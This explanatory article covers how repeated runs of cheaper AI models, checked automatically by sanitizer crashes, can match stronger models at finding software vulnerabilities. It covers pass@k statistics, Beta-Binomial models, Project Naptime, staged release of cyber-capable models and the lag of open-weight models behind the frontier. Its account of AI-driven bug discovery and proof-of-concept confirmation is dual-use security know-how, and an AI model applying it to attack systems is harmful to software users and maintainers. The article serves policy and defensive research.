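# Repeated sampling and automatic crash checks: how far cheap AI models can match stronger ones at finding software bugs

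## Bug finding by AI and the idea of many cheap attempts

Repeated sampling, in software security, means running an AI model many times on the same bug-finding task and collecting whatever the runs find. The method is most useful when a computer can tell real bugs from false ones, because nobody then has to read through the failures. It matters for AI policy because the models that anyone can download tend to be weaker but much cheaper than the best commercial models, so an attacker or a defender can run a weak model many times instead of a strong one a few times.

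### Vulnerabilities, fuzzing and crashes

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an outsider can use to make the program do something its owner does not want, such as crash, leak data or run the outsider's own code. Many are memory-safety errors, in which a program written in a language like C reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for a piece of data. Most publicly known vulnerabilities have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number, that identifies their entry in a shared catalogue. CVE-2025-37899, for example, is a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day while the software's maintainers do not know of it. An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some users have not yet patched (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026).

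*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey with co-authors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how such a flaw is usually handled. A researcher picks a target, finds a weakness, proves that it is real (normally by triggering it) and reports it. The maintainer then writes and releases a patch, and users install it. The finder customarily gives the maintainer a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing the details. This custom rests on the assumption that discoveries are rare and that nobody else will find the same flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5.7% of privately held zero-days are rediscovered each year. Cheap automated search could raise that rate.

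Fuzzing is the older form of automated search, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds its target very large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. It costs little to run and requires little understanding of the code, but it can miss a flaw that only a rare combination of conditions triggers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports, for example, that testing tools had executed a faulty line in the video library FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem.

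Fuzzers work better with a sanitizer, which is code that a developer compiles into a program to catch errors such as reading outside a buffer. When the sanitizer catches an error, it stops the program and prints a report. Without it, the program may read the wrong memory and keep running with no sign of the error.

A proof-of-concept input makes the vulnerable program fail in the way a bug report claims. With one, anyone can test the report by running the program on the input and checking whether the sanitizer stops it.

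### How a model searches code, and why it misses

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a typical run at Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They place a program and its source code in an isolated container and ask the model to look for a vulnerability. The model reads parts of the code, guesses where a flaw might lie, runs the program to test the guess, and tries again if the guess fails. At the end, it either states that no bug exists or produces a report that includes a proof of concept. The harness is the software around the model that selects the code, supplies the tools and collects the findings.

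Two such runs can end differently even when the model, code and instructions are identical. A language model produces text in small pieces, and the software normally picks each piece at random from the likelier candidates. These choices add up over a long run. One run opens the faulty file early and examines the right function closely, while another uses its whole budget on a plausible idea that doesn't lead to the bug.

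Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, measured the effect on a production codebase whose flaws were not public. They ran 24 combinations of model and harness software twice each. An average run recovered between 68% and 91% of the security findings that the same model produced across both runs. Findings that appeared in both runs made up 35% to 83% of the combined total, so for the least consistent model about two thirds of the findings appeared in only one run. The recovery figures overstate how much a single run finds, because the average over two runs cannot fall below 50% and a third run would probably have added findings that both had missed. Each model first screened its own findings. The researchers then applied an independent source review and tried to confirm the remaining findings with proofs of concept.

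For a hard bug, the single-run success rate can be far lower. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (May 2025) reported finding that Linux kernel zero-day with OpenAI's o3 model, without tools or a harness. In a benchmark on a different kernel bug that he already knew about, o3 succeeded in 8 of 100 runs, according to a social-media post relayed by Intruder's *CVE-2025-37899* page. Strong models also need repeated runs. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, a thousand times on the OpenBSD operating system for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but they noted that "we can't know in advance which run will succeed".

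### The trade in a small example

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Its developer usually keeps it closed, offering it only through a service that the developer controls. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both kinds. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, but that developers permanently lose these options once they release a model's parameters, and users can often remove the refusals trained into it.

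The security vendor Hacktron compares the costs of two hypothetical models: a large one that finds a given zero-day with a probability of 90% per run, and a small one that finds it with a probability of 50% and costs a tenth as much. If the large model costs $10 a run, two runs of the small model find the bug 75% of the time for $2. Four runs find it about 94% of the time for $4, which is both cheaper and more reliable than one run of the large model. Ten runs cost the same $10 and miss the bug about once in a thousand times.

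The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, that the successful one is easy to recognise, and that the cheap model has some real chance of success. Hacktron's own benchmark shows how these assumptions may not hold. It used two real flaws that let an attacker bypass authentication in a login service. Neither causes a crash, and an average scan returned from about 30 to more than 1,000 candidate findings, depending on the model. Hacktron counted how often the two known flaws appeared among them and left out the step of sorting true findings from false ones. One small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed one of the flaws in all ten of its runs, so there is no sign that further runs would have helped.

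Drew Dennison, chief technology officer of the code-scanning company Semgrep, also told SC Media in July 2026 that "a cheap model run 10 times can beat an expensive one run once". Semgrep and Hacktron both sell scanning products built around such models. Academic evidence is thinner, at least for models that people can download. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) notes that most work on AI agents for finding and reproducing vulnerabilities uses frontier models through a paid interface.

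### Project Naptime

Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, stated the idea early and explicitly in June 2024. Glazunov and Brand (2024) described the team's research framework, Project Naptime, and proposed five design principles for testing models on vulnerability research. Three are that the model should have room to reason in writing, an interactive environment, and specialised tools such as a debugger. The other two are the basis of repeated sampling. "Perfect verification" means setting the task so that software can check a proposed solution automatically and with certainty. "Sampling strategy" means exploring several hypotheses through several independent runs. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would weigh different hypotheses within one run, but found this highly inefficient in practice. They also wrote that the strategy is not exhaustive search and does not need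 a large scale.

Naptime's developers tested the framework on CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark of small artificial programs with built-in flaws. Meta's researchers had given each model a whole source file and asked for a crashing input immediately, without written reasoning. They had concluded that the models of the day were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Naptime let the model browse the code, run scripts and use a debugger for up to 16 steps per run. When the model reported success, a separate controller checked whether the program had met the success condition, typically a crash. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the tests of more advanced memory corruption.

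Repetition accounts for only part of that gain. On the buffer-overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 in one attempt and 0.20 in twenty with Meta's original method. With Naptime's tools, it scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in ten. The twenty attempts without tools earned only partial credit, for inputs whose length happened to fall in the right range. Glazunov and Brand expected such guessing to level off at about 0.50.

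The memory-corruption scores needed correcting because many of the test programs contained a helper function that stopped the program on any character other than a letter or digit. A model could therefore cause a crash without finding the intended flaw, and the checker, which detected crashes reliably, counted it as a success. After Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's score after twenty runs fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The table lists the scores with Naptime's tools, using the corrected memory-corruption tests.

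| Model | Buffer overflow: 1 run | 10 runs | 20 runs | Memory corruption: 1 run | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

On memory corruption, ten runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo matched one run of GPT-4 Turbo, and ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash beat it. On buffer overflows, twenty runs of either small model scored far below a single run of GPT-4 Turbo, partly because the task did not mention that the program contained a vulnerability. When the researchers added that information, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 after twenty runs. They also observed that smaller models struggled to chain the many tool calls that a successful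 run required.

Far stronger models have since replaced all four, and the tests were easy in one important respect, since every program contained a bug and took its input in the same simple way. Glazunov and Brand thought that such tools still needed substantial progress before they would change a security researcher's daily work, and that progress came quickly. Naptime became Big Sleep, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recounts, and later in 2024 it found a memory-safety flaw in the database engine SQLite that extensive fuzzing had missed. Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025 AI agents had discovered, validated and patched real vulnerabilities without human intervention, and that within months open-weight models could also do the discovery and validation.

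### Why staged release depends on the lag

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, and said it would not release the model generally. Through Project Glasswing it gave access to large technology and security companies, a bank, the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said it did this because similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* page describes the aim as giving defenders "a head start". On 5 November 2026 OpenAI also limited access to GPT-6 Cyber, offering it first to a small number of approved customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

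Staged release gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time, but only until attackers have an equivalent model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on its cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry later estimated, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

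A lot of patching has to be done in that window of 4 to 7 months. When Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview's findings, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. The disclosure period usually lasts three months, and research cited by Lbath and colleagues found that in large organisations a patch for client software can then take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. On these figures, a repair can take more than nine months from the first report to installation on most machines, which is longer than the window. Losing even two months of the window would leave more machines unpatched when it closes.

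Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that an open release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without changing the kind of risk. He thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the same capability threshold, with little public evidence of new harm in the first month or so after its release. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely kept this view but said he was nervous about it. In July, Dennison thought that open-weight models had become good at detecting flaws but that none came close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working exploit.

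The published lag also depends on how many attempts each model gets. AISI gave every model five attempts at each of its narrower tasks, which is fair for comparing models, but an attacker would not keep to that limit. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the same money would pay for roughly 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek. The relevant measure for staged release is therefore the effective lag, the time between a frontier model reaching a level of bug finding and an open-weight model reaching it with a stated budget of attempts. Defenders with access to the frontier model can also repeat their runs, so any estimate of the effective lag has to state what both sides spend.

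## How the chance of success grows with the number of attempts

The chance of success over a given number of attempts depends on how often a single run succeeds and on how much that rate varies from bug to bug. Because of this variation, two models with the same average success rate can gain very different amounts from repeated attempts.

### One bug with a fixed success rate

Suppose a model finds a particular bug with probability p in each run, and the runs do not affect one another. One run misses the bug with probability 1 − p, and k runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one run finds it is therefore:

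pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a probability p = 0.1 of finding the bug, 10 runs find it 65% of the time, 20 runs 88% and 29 runs 95%. Each extra run cuts the chance of missing the bug by the same fraction, so that chance falls exponentially.

When the success rate per run, p, is small, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success, or 30 runs at 10%, 300 at 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%. As long as both rates are small, a cheap model with a tenth of a strong model's success rate needs about ten times as many runs to have the same chance. It saves money only if each run costs less than a tenth as much.

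Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* that pass@k is only an upper limit on the success rate of a user who cannot reliably tell which run succeeded.

### Estimating pass@k from test runs

A tester does not know p, but can run the model n times and count c successes. The simplest approach is to put c/n in place of p in the formula. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, that the resulting estimate of the chance of success is biased. It is too low on average because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so underestimating p raises the calculated chance of failure more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

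Chen and colleagues' unbiased estimator is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The runs in any group of k all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the average value of the share is also (1 − p)^k.

With one success in ten runs, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%, because a random choice of five runs includes the successful one half the time. Putting 0.1 into the formula gives 41%. The estimator works only when n is at least k, so ten runs cannot give a direct estimate of pass@20.

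Chen and colleagues used 200 runs per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems with one run each and 70.2% with 100 runs each. They printed three of the problems, which had single-run success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten runs would almost certainly solve the first, and would solve the second 84% of the time and the third 5%.

They also found that the best temperature depends on k. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single run and 0.8 for 100 runs, since more varied answers help when only one has to be right. A test tuned for single runs can therefore understate how well the same model does over many runs.

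### Why an average success rate misleads

A benchmark usually reports pass@1 averaged over many bugs. The table shows the average share of bugs found after more runs for three imaginary sets of bugs, each with an average pass@1 of 10%.

| Success rates in the set | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bug has p = 0.1 | 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
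| Half have p = 0.2, half have p = 0 | 10% | 34% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| p follows a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution | 10% | 21% | 31% | 41% | 53% |

In the second set, repeated runs soon find every bug that the model can find, and further runs add nothing. In the third set, the success rates follow a Beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a mean of a/(a + b), which is 0.1 here. With the values of a and b used here, about 62% of the bugs have a success rate below 1% and a few have rates close to 100%, so the model finds the easy bugs immediately and makes slow progress on the rest.

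For a given average pass@1, repeated runs help most when all the bugs are equally difficult. Putting a benchmark's average pass@1 into the formula for a single bug therefore overestimates the benefit of more runs whenever the bugs differ in difficulty.

The same calculation shows how a search slows down. In the third set, a single run on a randomly chosen bug succeeds 10% of the time. After 20 failed runs on the same bug, the next run has only about a 0.5% chance of success, because a bug that 20 runs have missed is probably hard to find.

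Differences between bugs also limit how much a tester can learn by repeating runs on a small benchmark. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates two sources of error in an average success rate. More runs per task reduce the error from randomness in individual runs, but only more tasks reduce the error from the choice of tasks.

By their formula, if a tester draws 20 bugs from a population like the second set in the table and runs the model ten times on each, the standard error of the average is 3.0 percentage points. With 1,000 runs on each bug, it is still 2.2 points.

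### The Beta-Binomial model

To predict success rates for many models and bugs together, researchers need a rule that links them. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, a benchmark that the security company AISLE built from its own published discoveries, use this one:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + θ − δ

The left side is the log-odds of success, which turns a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit. On the right, θ is the strength of the model with its settings, δ is the difficulty of the bug, and α is the log-odds for an average model on an average bug. If an average model finds an average bug half the time, a model one unit stronger finds it 73% of the time. The stronger model finds a bug two units harder than average 27% of the time.

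Real results depart from this rule because a model may be unusually good or bad at a particular bug. The Beta-Binomial model accounts for this by drawing the actual success rate q for each pair from a Beta distribution with parameters κp and κ(1 − p), where p is the predicted rate and κ is the concentration. This distribution has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/(κ + 1). When κ is large, q stays close to p, and the model approaches the ordinary binomial one, in which every run succeeds with probability p. When κ is small, q is often close to 0 or 1.

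The supplement to *HoF-Bench* first states that a small κ means passes "agree less than independent coin flips would predict", and then that it means they are "more correlated" than binomial sampling allows. These descriptions conflict, and a short calculation shows which is right.

Given q, two runs both succeed with probability q². Averaged over the possible values of q, this is p² + p(1 − p)/(κ + 1), whereas independent runs at rate p would both succeed with probability p². The extra term is the covariance of the two runs. Dividing it by p(1 − p), the variance of a single run, gives a correlation of 1/(κ + 1). The chance that both runs have the same outcome is:

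1 − 2p(1 − p) × κ/(κ + 1)

This rises as κ falls, so repeated runs on the same bug agree more when κ is small. The supplement's second description is therefore correct.

The confusion probably comes from the word overdispersion, which means that success counts vary more than binomial sampling predicts. The counts vary more from one pair of model and bug to another because runs within each pair agree more often. With p = 0.5 and four runs per pair, a binomial model predicts that 12.5% of pairs will have either no successes or four. With κ = 1, the figure is 55%.

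The runs look correlated only to someone who knows p but not q. Once q is fixed, they are independent, and one run doesn't influence the next.

The effect on repeated sampling can be large. AISLE's *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* reports a κ of about 6.8 on bugs chosen because models found them in some runs and missed them in others. If p is 0.1, the chance that at least one of 20 runs succeeds is 88% under the binomial model but only 63% with that κ. It falls to 31% with κ = 1, which gives the Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution in the table.

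Simecek and colleagues also found, in an approximate leave-one-out comparison, that the Beta-Binomial version with its extra parameter predicted results much better than the binomial one. The difference in log predictive density was 155, with a standard error of 21. Predictions did not improve further when they let some bugs separate strong from weak models more sharply than others.

The model gives every bug a success rate above zero, so it predicts that enough runs will eventually find every bug. This limitation matters when the number of runs is large, because the model cannot represent cases like the second set in the table, where no number of runs would find half the bugs.

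### Large Language Monkeys

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study of repeated sampling. It covers mathematics and programming, not security. The researchers ran models up to 10,000 times on each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one run solved, which is pass@k averaged over the problems.

The paper's result on SWE-bench Lite attracted the most attention. The benchmark asks a model to fix real problems reported in open-source software and checks each fix with the project's own tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

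Brown and colleagues also compared the prices of three models run in the same harness. Five runs of the DeepSeek model per problem solved 29.6% of the problems for a total of $10.80. One run per problem solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the same price per run, the 250 DeepSeek runs behind the headline figure would have cost about $1.80 per problem, roughly ten times as much as one run of Claude. Brown and colleagues did not run the stronger models repeatedly on SWE-bench Lite, so their results do not show how a weak and a strong model compare when both get repeated runs.

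The benefit also depended on the task. With equal compute, the smaller of two Llama 3 models solved more problems on three mathematics benchmarks, but the larger one almost always did better on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000, while all eight models in the older Pythia family solved none even with 10,000. Brown and colleagues thought that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

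Many of the curves of coverage against the number of runs, k, approximately fitted the equation log(coverage) ≈ a × k^b. This power of k suggested that repetition followed a scaling law like those that describe how models improve with more training.

### Where the power law comes from

That result is puzzling at first. If the chance of failure on each problem falls exponentially, one might expect the average over many problems to do the same, but a power law falls much more slowly.

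Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this difference using Brown and colleagues' runs on 128 mathematics problems and a separate set of repeated attempts to make models answer 159 harmful requests. On each individual problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The power law came from averaging over problems of varying difficulty. Easy problems are usually solved within a few attempts, so the remaining failures come from increasingly hard problems, which take more attempts to solve.

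The average provably follows a power law with exponent b if the distribution of single-run success rates p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the reverse is also true. A Beta(α, β) distribution, for example, gives an exponent of α. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B Instruct, did not follow a power law because repeated attempts succeeded on every request within the budget, leaving no group of very hard cases.

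For the Beta(0.1, 0.9) set in the table, the exponent is 0.1, so the share of bugs missed falls in proportion to k^(−0.1). Halving that share takes about 1,000 times as many runs. Twenty runs miss 69% of the bugs, and about 20,000 would miss 35%. With an exponent of 1, halving the share would take only twice as many runs. A cheap model therefore gains much more from repetition when few bugs have success rates close to zero.

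Brown and colleagues also noticed that, within a model family, the coverage curves had similar shapes when they plotted the number of runs on a logarithmic scale, but the weaker models' curves lay further to the right. A fixed shift on that scale means the weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the stronger model's runs to reach the same coverage.

The strength-and-difficulty rule predicts the same pattern for hard bugs. When p is small, the log-odds are almost equal to log p, so a one-unit gap in strength divides every success rate by about 2.7, and a two-unit gap divides it by about 7.4. With a two-unit gap, the weaker model therefore needs about 7.4 times as many runs on each hard bug. This ratio holds only if the same bugs are hard for both models, which is less certain when the models come from different developers.

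### Predicting beyond the runs in a test

Running a strong model 1,000 times on every bug is expensive, so researchers try to predict pass@k from fewer runs. The simplest method plots the measured part of the curve on logarithmic scales, fits a straight line to it and extends the line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identified several faults in this method: the points are not independent because they come from the same runs, some points are much more precise than others, and the curve may follow a power law, which is a straight line on these scales, only at far more runs than were tested.

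Another method fits a Beta-Binomial model to the number of successes on each problem and spends more of the sampling budget on problems with few successes, because the hardest problems determine the success rate when the number of attempts is large. Using 10,000 runs in total across all problems, it predicted the results of 10,000 runs on each problem more accurately than earlier methods did. It assumes that runs are independent, so it does not apply when later runs use information from earlier ones.

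Singh and Singh (2026) showed in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that any such prediction depends on its assumptions. If a test uses n runs per task and records how many tasks had each number of successes, the results generally determine pass@k only up to k = n. Beyond that, different distributions of task difficulty can produce the same test results but different values of pass@k. Adding more tasks with n runs each does not solve this.

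An analysis of Brown and colleagues' data shows how uncertain estimates from a small number of runs can be. For Llama 3 70B on mathematics problems, results from 16 runs per problem were compatible with a failure rate after 1,000 runs of anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. The rate calculated from the full data was 3.1%. With 64 runs per problem, the range narrowed to 3.1% to 3.2%. On CodeContests, even 16 runs gave a fairly narrow range of 50% to 78%.

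The Beta-Binomial predictions were reasonable, though somewhat too pessimistic, in three of the four cases that Singh and Singh examined. In the fourth, a set of school mathematics problems, the prediction understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. The model solved almost all of those problems in more than 20% of its runs, but it solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 runs. A smooth curve fitted to the easy problems did not predict this exception, and in a search for bugs, such an exception could be the one serious flaw.

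These limits apply to most of the available security tests. AISI's narrower tasks had five attempts each, and *HoF-Bench* had four per model and setting. Their results give direct estimates of pass@5 and pass@4, respectively, but a figure for 50 or 100 cheap runs requires an assumption about how many very hard bugs there are.

### What zero successes in ten runs means

A model that misses a bug in all ten runs may still have a true success rate above zero. If its success rate per run is p, all ten runs fail with probability (1 − p)^10, which equals 5% when p is about 0.26. Ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

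Claude Haiku 4.5's ten misses in Hacktron's benchmark are consistent with p = 0.26, in which case it would almost certainly find the bug within another 20 runs, but also with p = 0, in which case it never would. The upper limit on p falls slowly as failures accumulate, to about 3% after 100 and 1% after about 300. For each CodeContests problem on which a Pythia model failed 10,000 times, the limit is about 0.03%.

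Even 10,000 failures do not prove that p is zero. Llama 3 70B never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems that Singh and Singh analysed. Treating its success rates on those 87 as exactly zero gave a failure rate of 71% after 1,000 runs. A standard statistical adjustment that allows for small positive rates lowered it to 68%.

### Many fresh runs or one longer run

The same money can instead pay for one long run, in which the model remembers what it has already tried. Whether this is better depends on how a run's chance of success changes as it goes on.

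If the chance of success per token (the small pieces of text that models read and write) stayed the same throughout a run, five runs of a million tokens each would find a bug as often as one run of five million. If the chance falls as the run goes on, restarting is better. For example, suppose a run finds a certain bug 30% of the time within its first million tokens and 50% of the time within five million. At least one of five short runs will then find it 83% of the time. If the chance rises, perhaps because the model has to read a lot of code first, one long run is better. Suppose it succeeds only 2% of the time within a million tokens but still 50% within five million. At least one of five short runs will then find the bug only about 10% of the time.

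Published comparisons show both patterns. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tested models on interactive search tasks with a fixed budget of 48 steps. Splitting the budget into several independent runs and keeping the best result gave better results than one continuous run for every model and task. The paper proves that splitting has no advantage in theory, since a single run could follow the same search. In practice, the models explored too little once they had started in one direction, much as Glazunov and Brand found with Naptime.

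In competitive programming the result was the opposite. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared independent attempts with repeated checking and revision of one answer, and revision did better at every token budget. At 160,000 tokens, revision scored about 0.49, against 0.45 for independent attempts. Combining the two methods gave the best results, with up to 16 parallel runs of 16 revision rounds each.

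Whether more attempts or longer ones work better can also differ between similar benchmarks. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight short attempts with one attempt that included long written reasoning. The eight attempts were 1.3 percentage points more accurate on LiveCodeBench, for similar time and energy, but the single long attempt was 1.3 points more accurate on HumanEval+ and also faster. *WybeCoder* (2026), which concerns programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness, found that the best split between making runs longer and doing more of them depended on the total budget.

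*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), compared spending a fixed token budget on one deep run with splitting it across several shallower ones. Splitting helped most on question-answering benchmarks and least on tasks where the environment keeps changing as the model acts. Finding bugs with tools is a task of the latter kind, which suggests that very short runs would waste much of the budget on repeated preparation.

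They also had results for 71 cybersecurity exercises, but used them only to measure the effect of longer runs. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per run. The models were told whether each answer was correct and could try again. A crash gives a bug-finding model similar feedback, so one long run can contain many attempts that build on each other.

The results of these studies support giving each run enough tokens to understand the code and test several ideas, then using the remaining tokens for fresh runs. However, none of the studies compared fresh runs with longer ones at equal cost on bugs that a crash could confirm.

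## What a crash confirms

For memory-safety errors, a sanitizer crash can automatically identify the successful runs. The crash shows that a specific input triggers a specific kind of error in a specific build of a program. A bug report usually claims more, and those further claims need separate evidence.

### The check, step by step

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical form of the check. The benchmark contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, all from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service. A model receives the source code of a vulnerable program and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it.

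The tester first compiles the vulnerable program with a sanitizer, which makes the compiler insert checks around risky operations such as memory reads and writes. The tester then runs the program on the model's input. If a check fails, the sanitizer reports the type of error, its location in the code and the call stack (the chain of functions running at that moment). Finally, the tester runs the same input on a version with the developers' fix. The input passes if the vulnerable version crashes and the fixed version does not.

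In one task, the image program GraphicsMagick failed to check that a block of data in a file was at least five bytes long. GPT-4.1 built a file with an empty block, which caused no crash. It then added one byte, and the sanitizer reported a read past the end of a buffer. The developers' fix added the missing length check, so the same file did not crash the fixed version.

The run on the fixed version ties the crash to something the developers changed. Without that run, the crash could come from any fault in the program. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead ties the crash to the bug by requiring the expected type of error at the expected location. Both tests work only for bugs that somebody already understands.

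A new bug has no fixed version, so the finder has only the first crash until someone writes a patch. The software described in *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) automatically applies a proposed patch to a saved copy of the compiled program, recompiles the parts that changed, reruns the crashing input and then runs the project's own tests.

### What sanitizers catch and miss

AddressSanitizer, the most widely used sanitizer, surrounds each buffer with off-limits memory and stops any program that touches it. It also keeps released memory out of use for a while to catch code that still refers to it. Other sanitizers detect other kinds of errors.

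| Sanitizer | What it catches | Examples of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | Access outside a buffer; use of released memory | An access that jumps over the forbidden zone into another valid buffer; use of released memory after the program has reused it |
| MemorySanitizer | Decisions that depend on memory the program never filled in | Access outside a buffer, if the memory there holds valid data |
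| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Operations that the language leaves undefined, such as overflow of a signed integer | Most uses of released memory |
| ThreadSanitizer | Two threads using the same data without coordination | Conflicts between threads that the test run did not produce |

Sanitizers examine only the code that a given input executes. A crash is strong evidence of an error, but a run without a crash gives little information about the rest of the program. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) notes that some kinds of bug, including logic errors and most web vulnerabilities, never trigger a sanitizer.

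The gaps also affect the run on the fixed version, where a crash can disappear while the bug remains. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, found four inputs that stopped crashing a program after code changes that seemed unrelated to the bug. They suspected that a change in memory layout might have hidden the error from the sanitizers.

### What a check costs

The tester compiles each version of the program once, and each check then takes a single run. AddressSanitizer makes a program run about half as fast, but a typical fuzz driver still handles an input in a fraction of a second. Klees and colleagues ran 57,142 crashing inputs on 812 versions of one small program, or about 46 million checks. The model's own work takes far longer. Ding and Wu (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 up to four hours per task in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*.

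Checking an input costs about the same whichever model proposed it, because the computer runs the same program on the file. A weaker model may submit more bad inputs for each good one, and some of these may run until they hit a time limit, but the extra machine time costs little compared with the model's runs.

Producing an input worth checking takes much more work than checking it, and the choice of model does matter for this step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, analysed 300 runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for bugs. They used a language model to label how Qwen spent its time in each run. Forming ideas about possible bugs took about a quarter of the time, and testing them took the other 73.8%. Testing included tracing how data reached the suspect code, running the program and building a proof of concept.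 Testing one idea took 11.1 times as much effort as forming it. In an average run, Qwen formed 32 ideas and began to test 24. It abandoned 63% of the tests it began.

Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that adds harmless code that looks vulnerable. With the same budget, five models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real bugs because they spent much of their effort on these decoys. The final crash check took no more work than before.

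### False crashes

A software library does not run by itself, so a tester needs a fuzz driver that calls its functions. If the driver misuses the library, for example by passing an invalid pointer, the sanitizer may report a real memory error that would not occur in any program that uses the library correctly.

This happens often when a language model writes the driver. *When Fuzzing Meets LLMs* (2024) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4 wrote about 40% of drivers correctly. In *CKGFuzzer* (2024), fuzzing with model-written drivers produced 199 distinct crashes, and an automatic classifier attributed 168 of them (84%) to misuse of the library. The classifier counted doubtful cases as misuse, which may inflate the figure, although a manual check of a tenth of these cases found no mistakes. *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (2023), whose system filtered out faulty drivers, reported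 33 genuine new bugs from 49 crashes.

These rates come from work in 2023 and 2024, and current models probably write better drivers. The problem is also smaller when a project already has a driver, as every OSS-Fuzz project does. Benchmarks built on OSS-Fuzz therefore largely avoid this source of error, which someone searching less-tested code would face.

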